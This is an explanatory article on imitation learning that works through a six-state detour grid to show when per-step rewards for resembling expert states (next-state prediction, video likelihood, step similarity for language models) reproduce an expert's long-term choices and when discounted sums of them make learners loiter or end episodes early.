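# Per-step rewards learned from expert states, and the long-term goals they can miss

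## Rewards, values and demonstrations, with one worked example

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program (the learner) learns a skill from recordings of a person or another program that already has it (the expert). Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, nobody has a good formula for a clean table or a properly scrambled egg, but a cook can scramble an egg on camera. Both examples appear in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which takes them from earlier work.

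One way to use such a recording is to turn it into a score for each step. The learner scores higher the closer its situation is to one the expert was in, or would have been in, and standard trial-and-error methods then train it to increase its score. The engineer doesn't have to write the reward formula, but the score leaves out the expert's reasons. Experts regularly accept something bad now for something good later (a chess player gives up a piece to win the game), and a score for resemblance at a single moment doesn't account for the later gain. When does such a score lead the learner to the expert's long-term result, and when does it lead to behaviour the expert would reject?

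### States, moves and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations a decision maker can be in) and a set of actions available in each state. It also has transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and a reward, a number the decision maker receives at each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Many tasks come in episodes, which end when the decision maker enters a final state.

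A very small MDP is enough to show the difficulty. The detour example has six states on a grid and deterministic transitions.

| State | Grid position | Reward on entering | Moves available |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | (0,0) | none | to B, to D1, wait |
| B | (1,0) | +1, episode ends | none |
| D1 | (0,1) | −1 | to D2, to X, wait |
| D2 | (0,2) | −1 | to G, wait |
| X | (1,1) | −2 | to G, wait |
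| G | (1,2) | +10, episode ends | none |

Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaves the decision maker in the same state. State B, one move from the start S, has a small reward. State G, three moves from S, has a large reward, but there are penalties along the way. The expert goes from S to D1, D2 and then G. Another route from D1 to G goes through X, which has a larger penalty than D2. The grid positions don't affect these rewards. They matter only for measuring the distance between states, which any resemblance score must do.

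### Adding up rewards over time

A decision maker who looks only at the next reward takes B, because +1 beats −1. To prefer the detour one has to add up rewards over several steps and decide how much the later ones count. The usual device is the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. The return is the discounted sum over an episode:

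return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second, and so on. (Economists usually write β for the same number.)

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for using a discount factor, γ. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode could go on for ever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also interprets γ as a survival probability, with a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.9 suits an interaction expected to last about ten steps, and γ = 0.5 suits one expected to last about two. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent "completely myopic".

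In what follows, a greedy learner picks the move with the best immediate score (γ = 0), while a farsighted learner maximises the return with γ well above 0. Both terms describe how a learner treats a score, whatever the score measures, so a learner can be greedy about money or about resemblance to an expert.

In the detour example γ is 0.9 unless another value stands beside the figure. The expert's three moves pay −1, −1 and 10, which makes 8 without discounting. With discounting the return is

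−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2

against 1 for going straight to B.

### Values, and how to work them out

Comparing whole routes is easy with six states but impractical with millions, because the number of possible routes grows too fast. Reinforcement learning instead assigns a number to each state. The value function V gives the expected return from a state onwards under some policy, and V* is the highest value any policy can achieve. The action value Q gives the expected return after taking a particular action in a particular state. The advantage is Q minus V. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates all three with chess, where V scores a position under a fixed way of playing, Q scores the position together with the next move, and the advantage is what that move gains over the player's usual play.

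The best values satisfy an equation that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in the 1950s:

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the detour example, the sum has a single term. Final states have value 0 because nothing follows them and the reward for entering them has already been counted.

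One can therefore start at the end and work backwards.

- From D2 the move to G pays 10 and ends the episode, so V*(D2) = 10. (Waiting one step first would give 0.9 × 10 = 9.)
- From X the same move is available for the same pay, so V*(X) = 10. The toll of 2 fell due on entering X and no longer counts.
- From D1 the move to D2 gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the move to X gives −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. Hence V*(D1) = 8.
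- From S the move to D1 gives −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and the move to B gives 1. Hence V*(S) = 6.2, which agrees with the sum over the whole route.

The action values and advantages follow from the same arithmetic. The figures for waiting assume one idle step and the best play afterwards.

| State | Action | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | to D1 | 6.2 | 0 |
| S | wait | 5.58 | −0.62 |
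| S | to B | 1 | −5.2 |
| D1 | to D2 | 8 | 0 |
| D1 | wait | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| D1 | to X | 7 | −1 |
| D2 or X | to G | 10 | 0 |
| D2 or X | wait | 9 | −1 |

When advantages are measured against V*, the best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and no action has a positive advantage. At S, moving to B gives the highest immediate reward but has the lowest advantage in the table. At D1, standing still for a step has a higher advantage than going through X.

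When the states are too many or too tangled to work backward by hand, a computer can find the same values with value iteration, which Murphy describes. It starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Starting from 0 everywhere, the first sweep gives S a value of 1 (from B), D1 a value of 0 (from waiting), and D2 and X their correct value of 10. The second sweep corrects D1 to 8 but leaves S at 1, and the third raises S to 6.2. The reward at G affects states one step further back with each sweep, so B looks like the best move from S during the first two sweeps.

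Once the values are right, good decisions need no further planning. Rawat and Rust explain that the optimal policy follows from V* by picking, in each state, the action that attains the maximum in Bellman's equation. A decision maker at S who knows that D1 is worth 8 only needs to compare −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 with 1. Looking one move ahead is enough to favour the detour because the 8 already includes the prize.

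### How patient the expert has to be

The expert's choice depends on γ as much as on the rewards. For a general γ the detour is worth −1 − γ + 10γ², and B is worth 1 whatever γ may be. The detour wins when

−1 − γ + 10γ² > 1, that is, when 10γ² − γ − 2 > 0

The left-hand side factors into (5γ + 2)(2γ − 1). The first bracket is always positive, so the sign depends on the second, and the expert detours only when γ exceeds 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two choices tie, since −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1. The detour is worth 0.2 at γ = 0.4 and 2 at γ = 0.6. This makes sense on the survival reading, because a decision maker who expects about two more steps has little use for a prize on the third.

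Only the first move is difficult. Someone already at D1 chooses between waiting forever, worth 0, and going on through D2, worth −1 + 10γ, so they go on if γ exceeds 0.1. A person with γ = 0.3 would therefore walk from D1 to G, as the expert does. They differ from the expert only at S, where they would take B, a tempting alternative to the step that looks bad.

### What a demonstration contains

So far the rewards have been known. An imitation learner instead has a record of what the expert did, and methods differ in what they need from that record and what they try to learn from it. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into methods that replicate the behaviour directly and methods that look for the hidden objective behind it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, make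 the same distinction between asking "how" an expert solves a task and "why" the expert behaves that way.

Behavioural cloning belongs on the "how" side. It is supervised learning of the expert's action in each demonstrated state, and training adjusts the policy to give the recorded actions the highest possible probability. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to map camera images to driving actions. Osa and colleagues recount that it drove a vehicle across North America. In the detour example, the data would be three pairs: at S go to D1, at D1 go to D2, at D2 go to G. A cloner that memorises them repeats the expert's route perfectly, without representing rewards or future states. Rawat and Rust point out that cloning doesn't require the expert to be good, unlike methods that assume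 optimal behaviour. It does require the expert's actions, and the data contain nothing about what to do at X.

Demonstrations often don't include the expert's actions. A video of a hand at work, for example, shows positions and movements but not the forces in the muscles. Even a complete record of the actions may be of little use to a learner with a different body. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Observation* that a slow robot cannot copy a fast one command for command. Learning from observation is imitation from recorded states alone. In the grid example, the learner would receive the four positions (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) and (1,2) and would have to find moves that produce something like them. This is trivial in such a small world, but it is a large part of the problem when a robot arm learns from video. The usual remedy is to let the learner try things out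 and score the states it reaches.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior" in a Markov decision process (MDP). *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the task more formally as finding the reward function that makes a given policy optimal in a known environment (an MDP with the rewards removed). Ng and Russell gave methods for the case in which the whole policy is known and for the more realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

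A recovered reward is appealing because it can guide behaviour in places where the expert never went. Rawat and Rust describe an application at Google Maps that is, to their knowledge, the largest published one in a real-world setting. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

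In the detour example, IRL would look for rewards under which no route beats the expert's route S, D1, D2, G. The true rewards qualify at γ = 0.9, but so does a reward of 0 everywhere, because it makes every behaviour optimal. At γ = 0.4 the true rewards no longer qualify, because they make the expert's first move a mistake. A reward function therefore explains behaviour only together with a discount factor, which whoever runs the inference has to assume or estimate.

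### Resemblance as a reward

A matching reward is any per-step score for how closely the learner's states resemble the expert's. It can be computed, for instance, from the gap between the state the learner reached and the state a model predicts the expert would have reached next. As in IRL, a reinforcement-learning algorithm learns from the reward, but as in cloning, there is no attempt to explain why the expert went where they went. Computing the reward requires only states.

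Anyone discussing such rewards can easily confuse the signal that the learner takes from the demonstrations, the horizon over which the learner maximises it, and the horizon attributed to the expert. Each can change independently of the others. The signal might be a matching score, an inferred reward or a learned value, and the learner might maximise it greedily or with a longer horizon. In the detour example, the expert's γ is above 0.5 whatever the learner does.

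It is hard to say whether a score for immediate resemblance can reproduce the behaviour of an expert who accepts losses now for a larger gain later. It might, because the expert who stepped to D1 had already weighed the tolls against the prize, and a learner that copies the step inherits that decision without having to make it. But the score for standing at D1 would be the same if G gave no reward, and a learner that maximises the sum of such scores over an episode is maximising something the expert did not consider.

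## Rewarding the learner for reaching the expert's next state

In *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping*, Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues (2018) at IBM in Tokyo present a method for learning from recordings that lack the expert's actions, as when a schoolteacher shows children how to write without telling them how much force to apply with each finger. A neural network learns from the recordings to predict the expert's next state, and a reinforcement learner earns a reward for reaching that state. The method is based on the idea that copying an expert's step also copies the decision behind it.

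### How the reward works

Training begins with the network θ (theta), which learns only from the expert's recorded states. Given the current state s, and usually a few earlier ones, the network outputs a prediction θ(s) of the expert's next state. Training minimizes the average squared distance between this prediction and the recorded next state. If the prediction errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), this also maximizes the probability of the recorded next states.

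Then the learner starts to act. Each step goes as follows.

1. The learner is in state s, and the network computes θ(s).
2. The learner takes an action and lands in a new state s′.
3. The learner receives the reward r = −ψ(‖s′ − θ(s)‖). The double bars stand for distance, and ψ (psi) is a function that sets how fast the reward falls as the distance grows.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the reward to update the policy.

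A matching reward based on a predicted next state is called a next-state reward. The network θ doesn't receive an action as input, so its prediction depends on what the expert tended to do. It therefore isn't a model of the environment, which would predict the result of a given action.

Kimura and colleagues tried three shapes for ψ. With a linear ψ, the reward falls steadily as the distance d grows. With a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the reward levels off, so a huge miss is penalized hardly more than a large one. The Gaussian shape, used in the experiments as a positive reward, is exp(−d/2σ²), which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. The parameter σ sets how quickly this reward falls as d grows.

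As a baseline, a network was also trained to reconstruct expert states one at a time, ignoring their order. The learner scores well whenever it reaches a state the network can reconstruct, meaning one that looks like something in the recordings. In the detour example, S is itself an expert state, so a learner that waits at S gets the same top score as one that moves to D1. With a network that predicts the next state, waiting at S scores lower because the expert had moved on.

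### Four experiments

The method went through four tests of increasing difficulty. In the table, d is the distance between the predicted and the actual outcome.

| Task | Expert recordings | What the network predicts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints | 2,000 episodes from a trained agent | next state | −10 tanh(d), minus a cost for large actions |
| Point moving to a target past an obstacle | 800 human-guided runs | next state, or next position only | exp(−d/2σ²) |
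| Flappy Bird | 10 episodes from a trained agent | next position of the bird | exp(−d/2σ²) |
| Super Mario Bros., stage 1-1 | 15 videos from five players, about 25,000 frames | next image | max(0, ζ − d) |

In the Reacher task, an arm must move its tip to a randomly placed target. The next-state reward did almost as well as a hand-written reward for closeness to the target, while the network that ignored order failed. Behavioural cloning also did relatively well, and Kimura and colleagues conclude that it is the better choice when the recordings include the expert's actions.

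A predictor that received the action along with the state performed poorly, probably because physics determines the next state once the action is known. Such a predictor can predict the outcome of a bad action as accurately as that of a good one, so the learner earns a high reward for either. Without the action as input, the prediction depends on what the expert would choose.

In Reacher, the arm took the shortest path only when the reward included a cost for large actions, so it didn't learn from resemblance alone. The method also beat a hand-written reward labelled "sparse", but that reward, −100 tanh(distance to target), gives useful feedback at every step, because the tip can never be more than about 0.6 from the target and tanh rises almost in proportion to the distance over that range.

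When the expert's actions weren't recorded, a program can try to infer them and clone those. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Expert State Sequences*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2019), also at IBM, trained a model on the learner's own experience to work out which action leads from one state to the next. They applied it to pairs of consecutive expert states and had the learner clone the inferred actions while also maximising the environment's reward. On a taxi-driving task and eight Atari games, this learner improved faster than reinforcement learning alone and found better policies than cloning from inferred actions alone. Because it received the true reward, it could still discover that a detour earns more reward overall, which Kimura's learner cannot discover from a score for resembling the expert.

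In the obstacle task, the recordings contained states but no actions, so ordinary cloning was impossible. The learner reached the target sooner with the next-state reward than with a hand-written one, and it did best when the network predicted only the learner's position. But the hand-written reward was a weak baseline, because it subtracted the distance to the target and added the distance to the obstacle. A point directly behind the target, as seen from the obstacle, therefore scored the same as the target.

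Flappy Bird is a game in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, and the only control is whether to flap. The hand-written reward was 0.1 for staying alive, 1 for passing a pipe and −1 for a collision. The next-state reward led to faster learning than this, and with only ten recorded episodes it also did clearly better than cloning. Kimura and colleagues attribute the faster learning to timing, because the large reward for passing a pipe arrives some time after the flap that made it possible, whereas the next-state reward follows each flap immediately. Of the four tasks, this one is the most relevant to long-term goals, because the expert's next position already reflects the coming pipe.

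For Super Mario Bros., the network's only input was small grey images from the game. The learner improved faster than learners rewarded for their score or for curiosity (reaching situations they couldn't predict), and it found a good policy sooner than one rewarded for distance travelled. Even with the distance reward, Mario didn't always reach the end of the stage. The threshold ζ was added for this game because without it Mario was rewarded for standing still at the start.

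Kimura and colleagues acknowledge that no single version of their reward worked in every environment without changes, and that their modelling of the "global temporal characteristics" of the expert's path could be improved. Their experiments support the claim that expert states alone can yield a usable reward, often one that speeds up learning. But none of the four tasks depends on a first move that is worse in the short term, like the step from S to D1, so the experiments leave open whether the reward preserves such moves.

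### Why copying a step might copy foresight

Kimura and colleagues offer a hypothesis, without a proof. They expect a learner that maximises the likelihood of the expert's next state to increase its future rewards as well, because the expert "inherently chooses actions that would maximize their expected future reward". Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The expert chose each move with the future in view.
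2. The state the expert reached next therefore reflects that foresight.
3. The learner earns the reward by reaching that state.
4. So a learner that maximises the reward reproduces the foresight.

The method assumes that whoever made the recordings planned ahead. This is reasonable for Reacher and Flappy Bird, where the demonstrators were agents already trained to play well, but less certain for people. The learner picks up the demonstrator's horizon, even if it is short. For example, a person with γ = 0.3 would go from S to B, and a network trained on that person's moves would predict B and steer the learner there.

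The detour example supports the claim that the next state reflects foresight. The expert compared 6.2 for the detour with 1 for B, and therefore moved to (0,1). An expert who considered only the next reward would have moved to a different state.

We still need to check that the learner earns the most by following the expert. Suppose the reward is r = −distance and the network has learned the expert's route perfectly. From S it predicts D1 at (0,1), from D1 it predicts D2 at (0,2), and from D2 it predicts G at (1,2).

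| State | Move | Matching reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | to D1 | 0 | −1 |
| S | wait | −1 | 0 |
| S | to B | −1.41 | +1 |
| D1 | to D2 | 0 | −1 |
| D1 | wait | −1 | 0 |
| D1 | to X | −1.41 | −2 |
| D2 | to G | 0 | +10 |
| D2 | wait | −1 | 0 |

(B lies at (1,0), and its distance from (0,1) is √2, or about 1.41. The same holds for X and D2.)

A greedy learner picks the move with the highest matching reward in each state, so it walks from S to D1, D2 and G. It incurs both tolls, collects the prize and ends with the expert's true return of 6.2. A greedy learner on the true reward looks just as far ahead but would take B, because the two rewards rank the three moves at S in opposite orders.

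A short-term loss alone therefore doesn't make matching fail. Here the learner has γ = 0 and the expert's γ is above 0.5, but the learner's behavior reflects the weight the expert gives to future rewards.

The choice of ψ makes no difference to a greedy learner as long as a larger distance always means a lower reward. With −tanh(d), the scores at S become 0, −0.76 and −0.89. With exp(−d), the Gaussian form for 2σ² = 1, they become 1, 0.37 and 0.24. D1 scores highest both times. The sizes and signs of the scores do matter to a learner that adds them up. The algorithms in the IBM experiments all maximise a discounted sum, so the greedy result covers only part of what those agents do.

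The matching rewards at S also rank the moves in the same order as the advantages computed earlier, which were 0 for D1, −0.62 for waiting and −5.2 for B. But distance on the grid doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Going to B is about eight times as bad as waiting for a step, yet it leaves the learner only 1.41 times as far from D1.

### The conditions behind the greedy result

The greedy learner succeeds because the example meets several conditions:

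- the learner is in a state that appears in the recordings;
- it can make the same transition as the expert;
- there is a single correct next state to aim for;
- the distance gives weight to what matters.

In the example, a learner that starts at S and always follows the prediction never leaves the recorded states. At X the network would have to extrapolate, since the expert never went there.

Burnwal and colleagues point out that two robots of the same make can differ in practice because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a heavier load or a more slippery floor. These differences, or a blocked path, may prevent the learner from following the expert state by state, a problem that is easy to overlook in a simulation. For such cases, their survey describes methods that compare how often the learner and the expert visit each state, without requiring the same sequence.

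The network needs a single next state to learn from because it minimises squared error, which makes it predict the average when recordings differ. Suppose half the recordings show the patient expert going from S to D1, and the other half show a person with γ = 0.3 going from S to B. The network then predicts the average of (0,1) and (1,0), which is (0.5, 0.5), where there is no state. S, B and D1 are all 0.71 away from that point, so waiting, taking B and starting the detour earn the same reward. Good experts can cause the same problem if they disagree. If half of them went from D1 to D2 and half went to X, the predicted state would be (0.5, 1.5), and a learner would earn as much by staying at D1 as by making either move.

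An exact match scores 0 under any distance, so when the prediction is right and the learner can reach the predicted state, no other state can score higher. But another state can score just as well if the distance leaves out part of the state. A distance that used only the first grid coordinate would treat S and D1 as identical, because both have 0 there, and a greedy learner would have no reason to move. Using the whole state can also cause problems, because real predictions are never exact and errors in unimportant parts can outweigh the part that matters. This may be why predicting only the position worked best in the obstacle task.

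### Scoring the next video frame by its likelihood

Later work replaced the distance with a probability. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video model on expert recordings and used its predictions to score the learner. Their method, VIPER, gives the reward

r = ln p(next frame | recent frames) + β × exploration bonus

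where p is the probability that the video model assigns to the frame that follows, and β sets the weight of a bonus for exploring. Without the bonus the learner's behaviour collapsed.

This reward is closely related to the IBM one. If p is a Gaussian of fixed width around a single predicted frame, then ln p equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance, which is a next-state reward with a different ψ. But a video model can also spread its probability over several possible frames. With the half-and-half recordings at S, it would give D1 and B a probability of 1/2 each, so both would earn ln 0.5 = −0.69 and waiting would score far lower. The learner would then do better by moving than by waiting, but would still have no reason to prefer the patient expert's move. In Escontrela and colleagues' experiments, a predictor with only one output for each situation did worse than their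 main video model, which they attributed to the predictor's inability to handle several possible futures.

The tests covered 28 tasks: 15 movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, seven Atari games and six robot-arm tasks from RLBench. For the movement tasks and games, the expert videos were the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes per task from agents trained on the true reward. A motion planner supplied 100 demonstrations for each robot task. The learners saw only images and received no task reward.

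The learners came close to the expert agents on the movement tasks and the games. On the robot tasks, they did better than an agent trained on the true reward, which arrives only after a long series of correct actions. This is good evidence that matching is useful in practice, because a learner that would rarely reach a distant reward by chance can still move towards it by matching expert frames along the way. However, these learners used a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.995, so they took into account resemblance scores over a hundred steps or more rather than greedily maximizing the next one.

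Escontrela and colleagues report that giving the video model too few past frames leads to "myopic behaviors" and poor performance. This is a different sense of "myopic" from the one that describes a learner with γ = 0. The number of past frames determines how much information about the present situation is available to the model, such as how far a movement has progressed, but doesn't affect how heavily the learner weights later rewards. A learner with γ = 0.995 can still behave badly if the reward is based on too short a stretch of video.

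In Pong, the reward covered too much because it also depended on the displayed score, which has very little bearing on where to move the paddle. The opponent never scored in the expert videos, so the video model had only seen a zero on the opponent's side of the scoreboard. As soon as the opponent won a point during the learner's training, the rewards became noisy and the learner played erratically. Masking the scoreboard when training the video model made the learned play more stable.

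The video model could also generalise to some extent. Escontrela and colleagues trained one on 23 tasks performed by one type of robot arm and 30 performed by another, with 20 tasks in common. Using the model's rewards, an arm then learned a task that only the other type had performed in the recordings. This loosens the requirement that the learner be in a demonstrated state, at least when the recordings cover the task and the arm separately.

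VIPER is still used as a baseline. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) retrains it on robot manipulation videos and combines its reward with the benchmark's sparse reward and an exploration bonus, with weights chosen for each task. Other methods compare images more directly. *TeViR* (2025), for example, generates a video of the task from a text description and compares the predicted frames with the learner's observations.

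*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares predicted and actual changes in the scene. Its model predicts how the scene should change over a short interval, expressed as a displacement in an internal numerical description of the image. The reward is the product of two measures of agreement between the predicted and actual displacements, minus a penalty of up to 0.3 for a mismatch in length. The first measure is the cosine of the angle between the displacements, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The second is the length of the shorter displacement divided by that of the longer.

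We can apply this to the detour example by using grid positions in place of their image descriptions. From S, the predicted displacement is one unit towards D1. The move to D1 scores 1. The move to B has the right length but is at a right angle to the prediction, so it scores 0. Waiting has a length of zero and scores −0.3. A greedy learner still chooses D1, but waiting now scores lower than going to B, the reverse of the order under plain distance. Zhang and colleagues intended the penalty to catch robots that stall or lose their grip. The expert would prefer waiting a step to taking B, so here the penalty puts the two mistakes in the wrong order.

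### Matching an expert's written steps

Language models can learn from next-step rewards too. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applied them to mathematical problems that small models almost never solve. Rewarding correct final answers teaches these models little, because nearly all their attempts fail, and training them to reproduce expert solutions word for word can make them worse.

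Their method, SRL, divides an expert's written solution into steps. For each training example, the model receives the problem together with the expert's steps so far. It writes out some private reasoning and then proposes the next step. The reward is the similarity between that step and the expert's:

R = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching elements in the two texts and T is their combined length. An identical step scores 1, a completely different one scores 0, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. The private reasoning doesn't count, so the model is free to reach the step in its own way.

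This is close to the greedy learner in the detour example. The state is the text written so far, and adding the expert's next step produces the expert's next state. Each training example ends after one step, so the model never adds up similarity over a whole solution. During training it also always starts from a demonstrated state, the text the expert wrote, but when it later solves a problem on its own, it has to continue from its own steps.

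Deng and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 difficult questions with solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. The scores below are averages over several mathematics competitions and tests.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.6 |
| Imitation of the full expert reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
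| Reward for the final answer, starting near the end of the expert's solution and working backwards | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the whole expert solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity step by step (SRL) | 27.6 |
| SRL, then reward for the final answer | 28.3 |

The improvement is real but modest. The individual scores listed for SRL actually average 26.9, which would put it only slightly ahead of the method that works backwards from the end. Some of the competitions have just 30 questions, so one more correct answer can raise a score by more than 3 points. Plain imitation lowered scores by much more than any of these differences. SRL's results also depended on leaving out examples where all the model's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without that filter, its average was 24.7, about the same as the original model's.

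It is hard to design a similarity measure that gives weight to what matters. If the expert writes "x = 12", a character-by-character comparison gives the incorrect "x = 21" a score of 0.83 and the correct "12 = x" only 0.5. A proof also often has more than one good next step, and the reward favours the one the expert chose. Deng and colleagues found that performance improved when they gave the model the title of the expert's next step, perhaps because the title narrows the choice.

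The gains were larger in programming. The researchers made 134,000 single-step examples from 5,000 successful problem-solving sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored only the model's command at each step. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the trained model fixed 14.8 per cent when told which files to edit, compared with 5.8 per cent for the original model. When it also had to find the files, it fixed 8.6 per cent, up from 3.2. An earlier model, trained by ordinary imitation from the same starting point, fixed 8.4 per cent when told the files and 4.2 per cent when it had to find them. That model predates the Claude sessions, so part of the difference may come from better data.

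Deng and colleagues note that the method needs good expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and a model that can already produce sensible attempts. Their best mathematical result came from training with SRL and then rewarding correct final answers, which step-by-step similarity does not take into account. *ZeroHero* (2026) uses the outcome throughout its second stage of training. Its language agents, with at most 50 million parameters, first imitate a larger model's successful episodes and then learn from the environment's own rewards, while the expert's responses continue to guide the language they produce alongside their actions.

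## What a matching reward does when it is added up over an episode

In the detour example, a greedy learner follows the expert's route because it compares only the scores for its next move. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms instead maximise a discounted sum of scores, so the same matching reward can lead them away from that route.

### Waiting can pay more than finishing

Suppose again that the network predicts the expert's next state perfectly, and let the reward be exp(−distance). An exact match earns 1, and a miss of one grid unit earns 0.37. The table gives the returns for five behaviors at γ = 0.9.

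| Behaviour | Return from exp(−distance) | Return from −distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the expert to G | 2.71 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Go to B | 0.24 | −1.41 | 1 |
| Wait at S for ever | 3.68 | −10 | 0 |
| Go to D1 and wait there for ever | 4.31 | −9 | −1 |
| Go to D2 and wait there for ever | 4.88 | −8.1 | −1.9 |

Under exp(−distance), the expert's route earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 before the episode ends. Waiting at S earns only 0.368 per step, but it continues forever, so its return is higher, at 0.368/(1 − 0.9) = 3.68. The best plan under this reward is to walk to D2 and stay there, one move from the prize. A learner that does this incurs both tolls and never collects the prize, so its true return is −1.9, the lowest in the table and worse than if it had stayed at S.

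Only the learner's horizon has changed, while the demonstrations and the expert are the same as before. At D2, finishing earns 1 and waiting forever earns 0.368/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 once γ exceeds 0.63. A learner with γ = 0.6 would still finish. A time limit on the episode doesn't remove the incentive to wait. At γ = 0.9, waiting one step at D2 and then finishing earns 0.37 + 0.9 = 1.27, so the learner gains by putting off the last move for as long as the limit allows.

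With −distance as the reward, the learner finishes because every departure from the expert's route lowers the return, waiting lowers it more the longer it lasts, and only the expert's route has a return of 0. A greedy learner still treats the two rewards alike. They differ in their effect when an episode ends, because the reward is 0 from then on. Ending the episode gives up future reward if the rewards are positive, but prevents further reductions in the return if they are negative.

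Adding a constant k to every step, so that the reward is k − distance, can change what the learner does. At D2, finishing earns k and waiting forever earns (k − 1)/(1 − γ), so waiting is better when k exceeds 1/γ, or 1.11 at γ = 0.9. The expert's route returns 2.71k and going to B returns k − 1.41, so B is better when k is below −0.83. The farsighted learner copies the expert when k is between −0.83 and 1.11, but leaves early if k is lower and loiters if it is higher.

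The reward can contain a negative constant that nobody chose. If camera noise adds 1 to every distance, even a perfect copy of the expert gets a reward of −1 at each step. The expert's route then returns −2.71 and B returns −2.41, so the learner takes B, which ends the episode sooner.

This bias disappears if every episode has the same length whatever the learner does, because a constant added to the reward at each step then adds the same amount to every return. Kimura and colleagues ran their robot arm for 400 steps an episode and their obstacle task for 500, so the sign of the reward probably had little effect there. In Flappy Bird, a collision ends the game, and the reward was positive, which favors longer episodes. That suits the task, because the player wants the bird to stay in the air as long as possible.

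The shape of the reward also starts to matter, because a narrower Gaussian gives less reward for a near miss. With exp(−distance/0.4), waiting at D2 earns 0.08 a step, or 0.82 in total at γ = 0.9, and the learner finishes. At γ = 0.99 the same per-step reward adds up to 8.2, and the learner waits again. Narrowing the curve further would help, but a learner still far from the expert's path would then get almost no guidance from the reward.

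### Mario at the starting line

Kimura and colleagues encountered a real case of loitering in Super Mario Bros. Their first reward for the game was 1 minus the distance between the predicted frame and the actual one. They say only that the 1 is "for the terminal condition", presumably because a reward of −distance alone would have favored dying early. But enemies don't appear until Mario moves, so a learner could stand safely at the start and collect a positive reward at every step.

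They replaced the 1 with 0.025, which they calculated from the reward for standing still, and set any negative result to 0. This suggests that a motionless Mario differed from the predicted frame by only about 0.025, far too little to offset a bonus of 1. The difference was small because most of the picture stays the same from one frame to the next, so a prediction of the next frame also resembles the current one. Any reward based on whole frames has this problem.

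The same repair works in the detour example. With max(0, 1 − distance), waiting earns exactly 0, the expert's moves earn 1 each, and the learner finishes with 2.71. The Dream2Reward score from the previous section goes further by subtracting 0.3 for a lack of movement, so waiting lowers the total. Both repairs require the designer to know how standing still affects what the reward measures. Neither stops the learner from prolonging an episode by moving in circles.

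### Loops and early exits

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the circles in its analysis of adversarial imitation. In adversarial imitation, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. It outputs D, the probability that a step came from the expert, and the learner gets more reward for steps with a higher D. The best-known such method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Researchers turn D into a reward in several ways, each with its own bias.

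| Reward | Sign | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | prolongs the episode |
| log D | never positive | ends the episode early |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | tends to end early at the start of training |

Most early rewards under the third formula are negative, even though the formula looks neutral, because an untrained learner is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low. The first thing the learner learns may then be to end the episode early.

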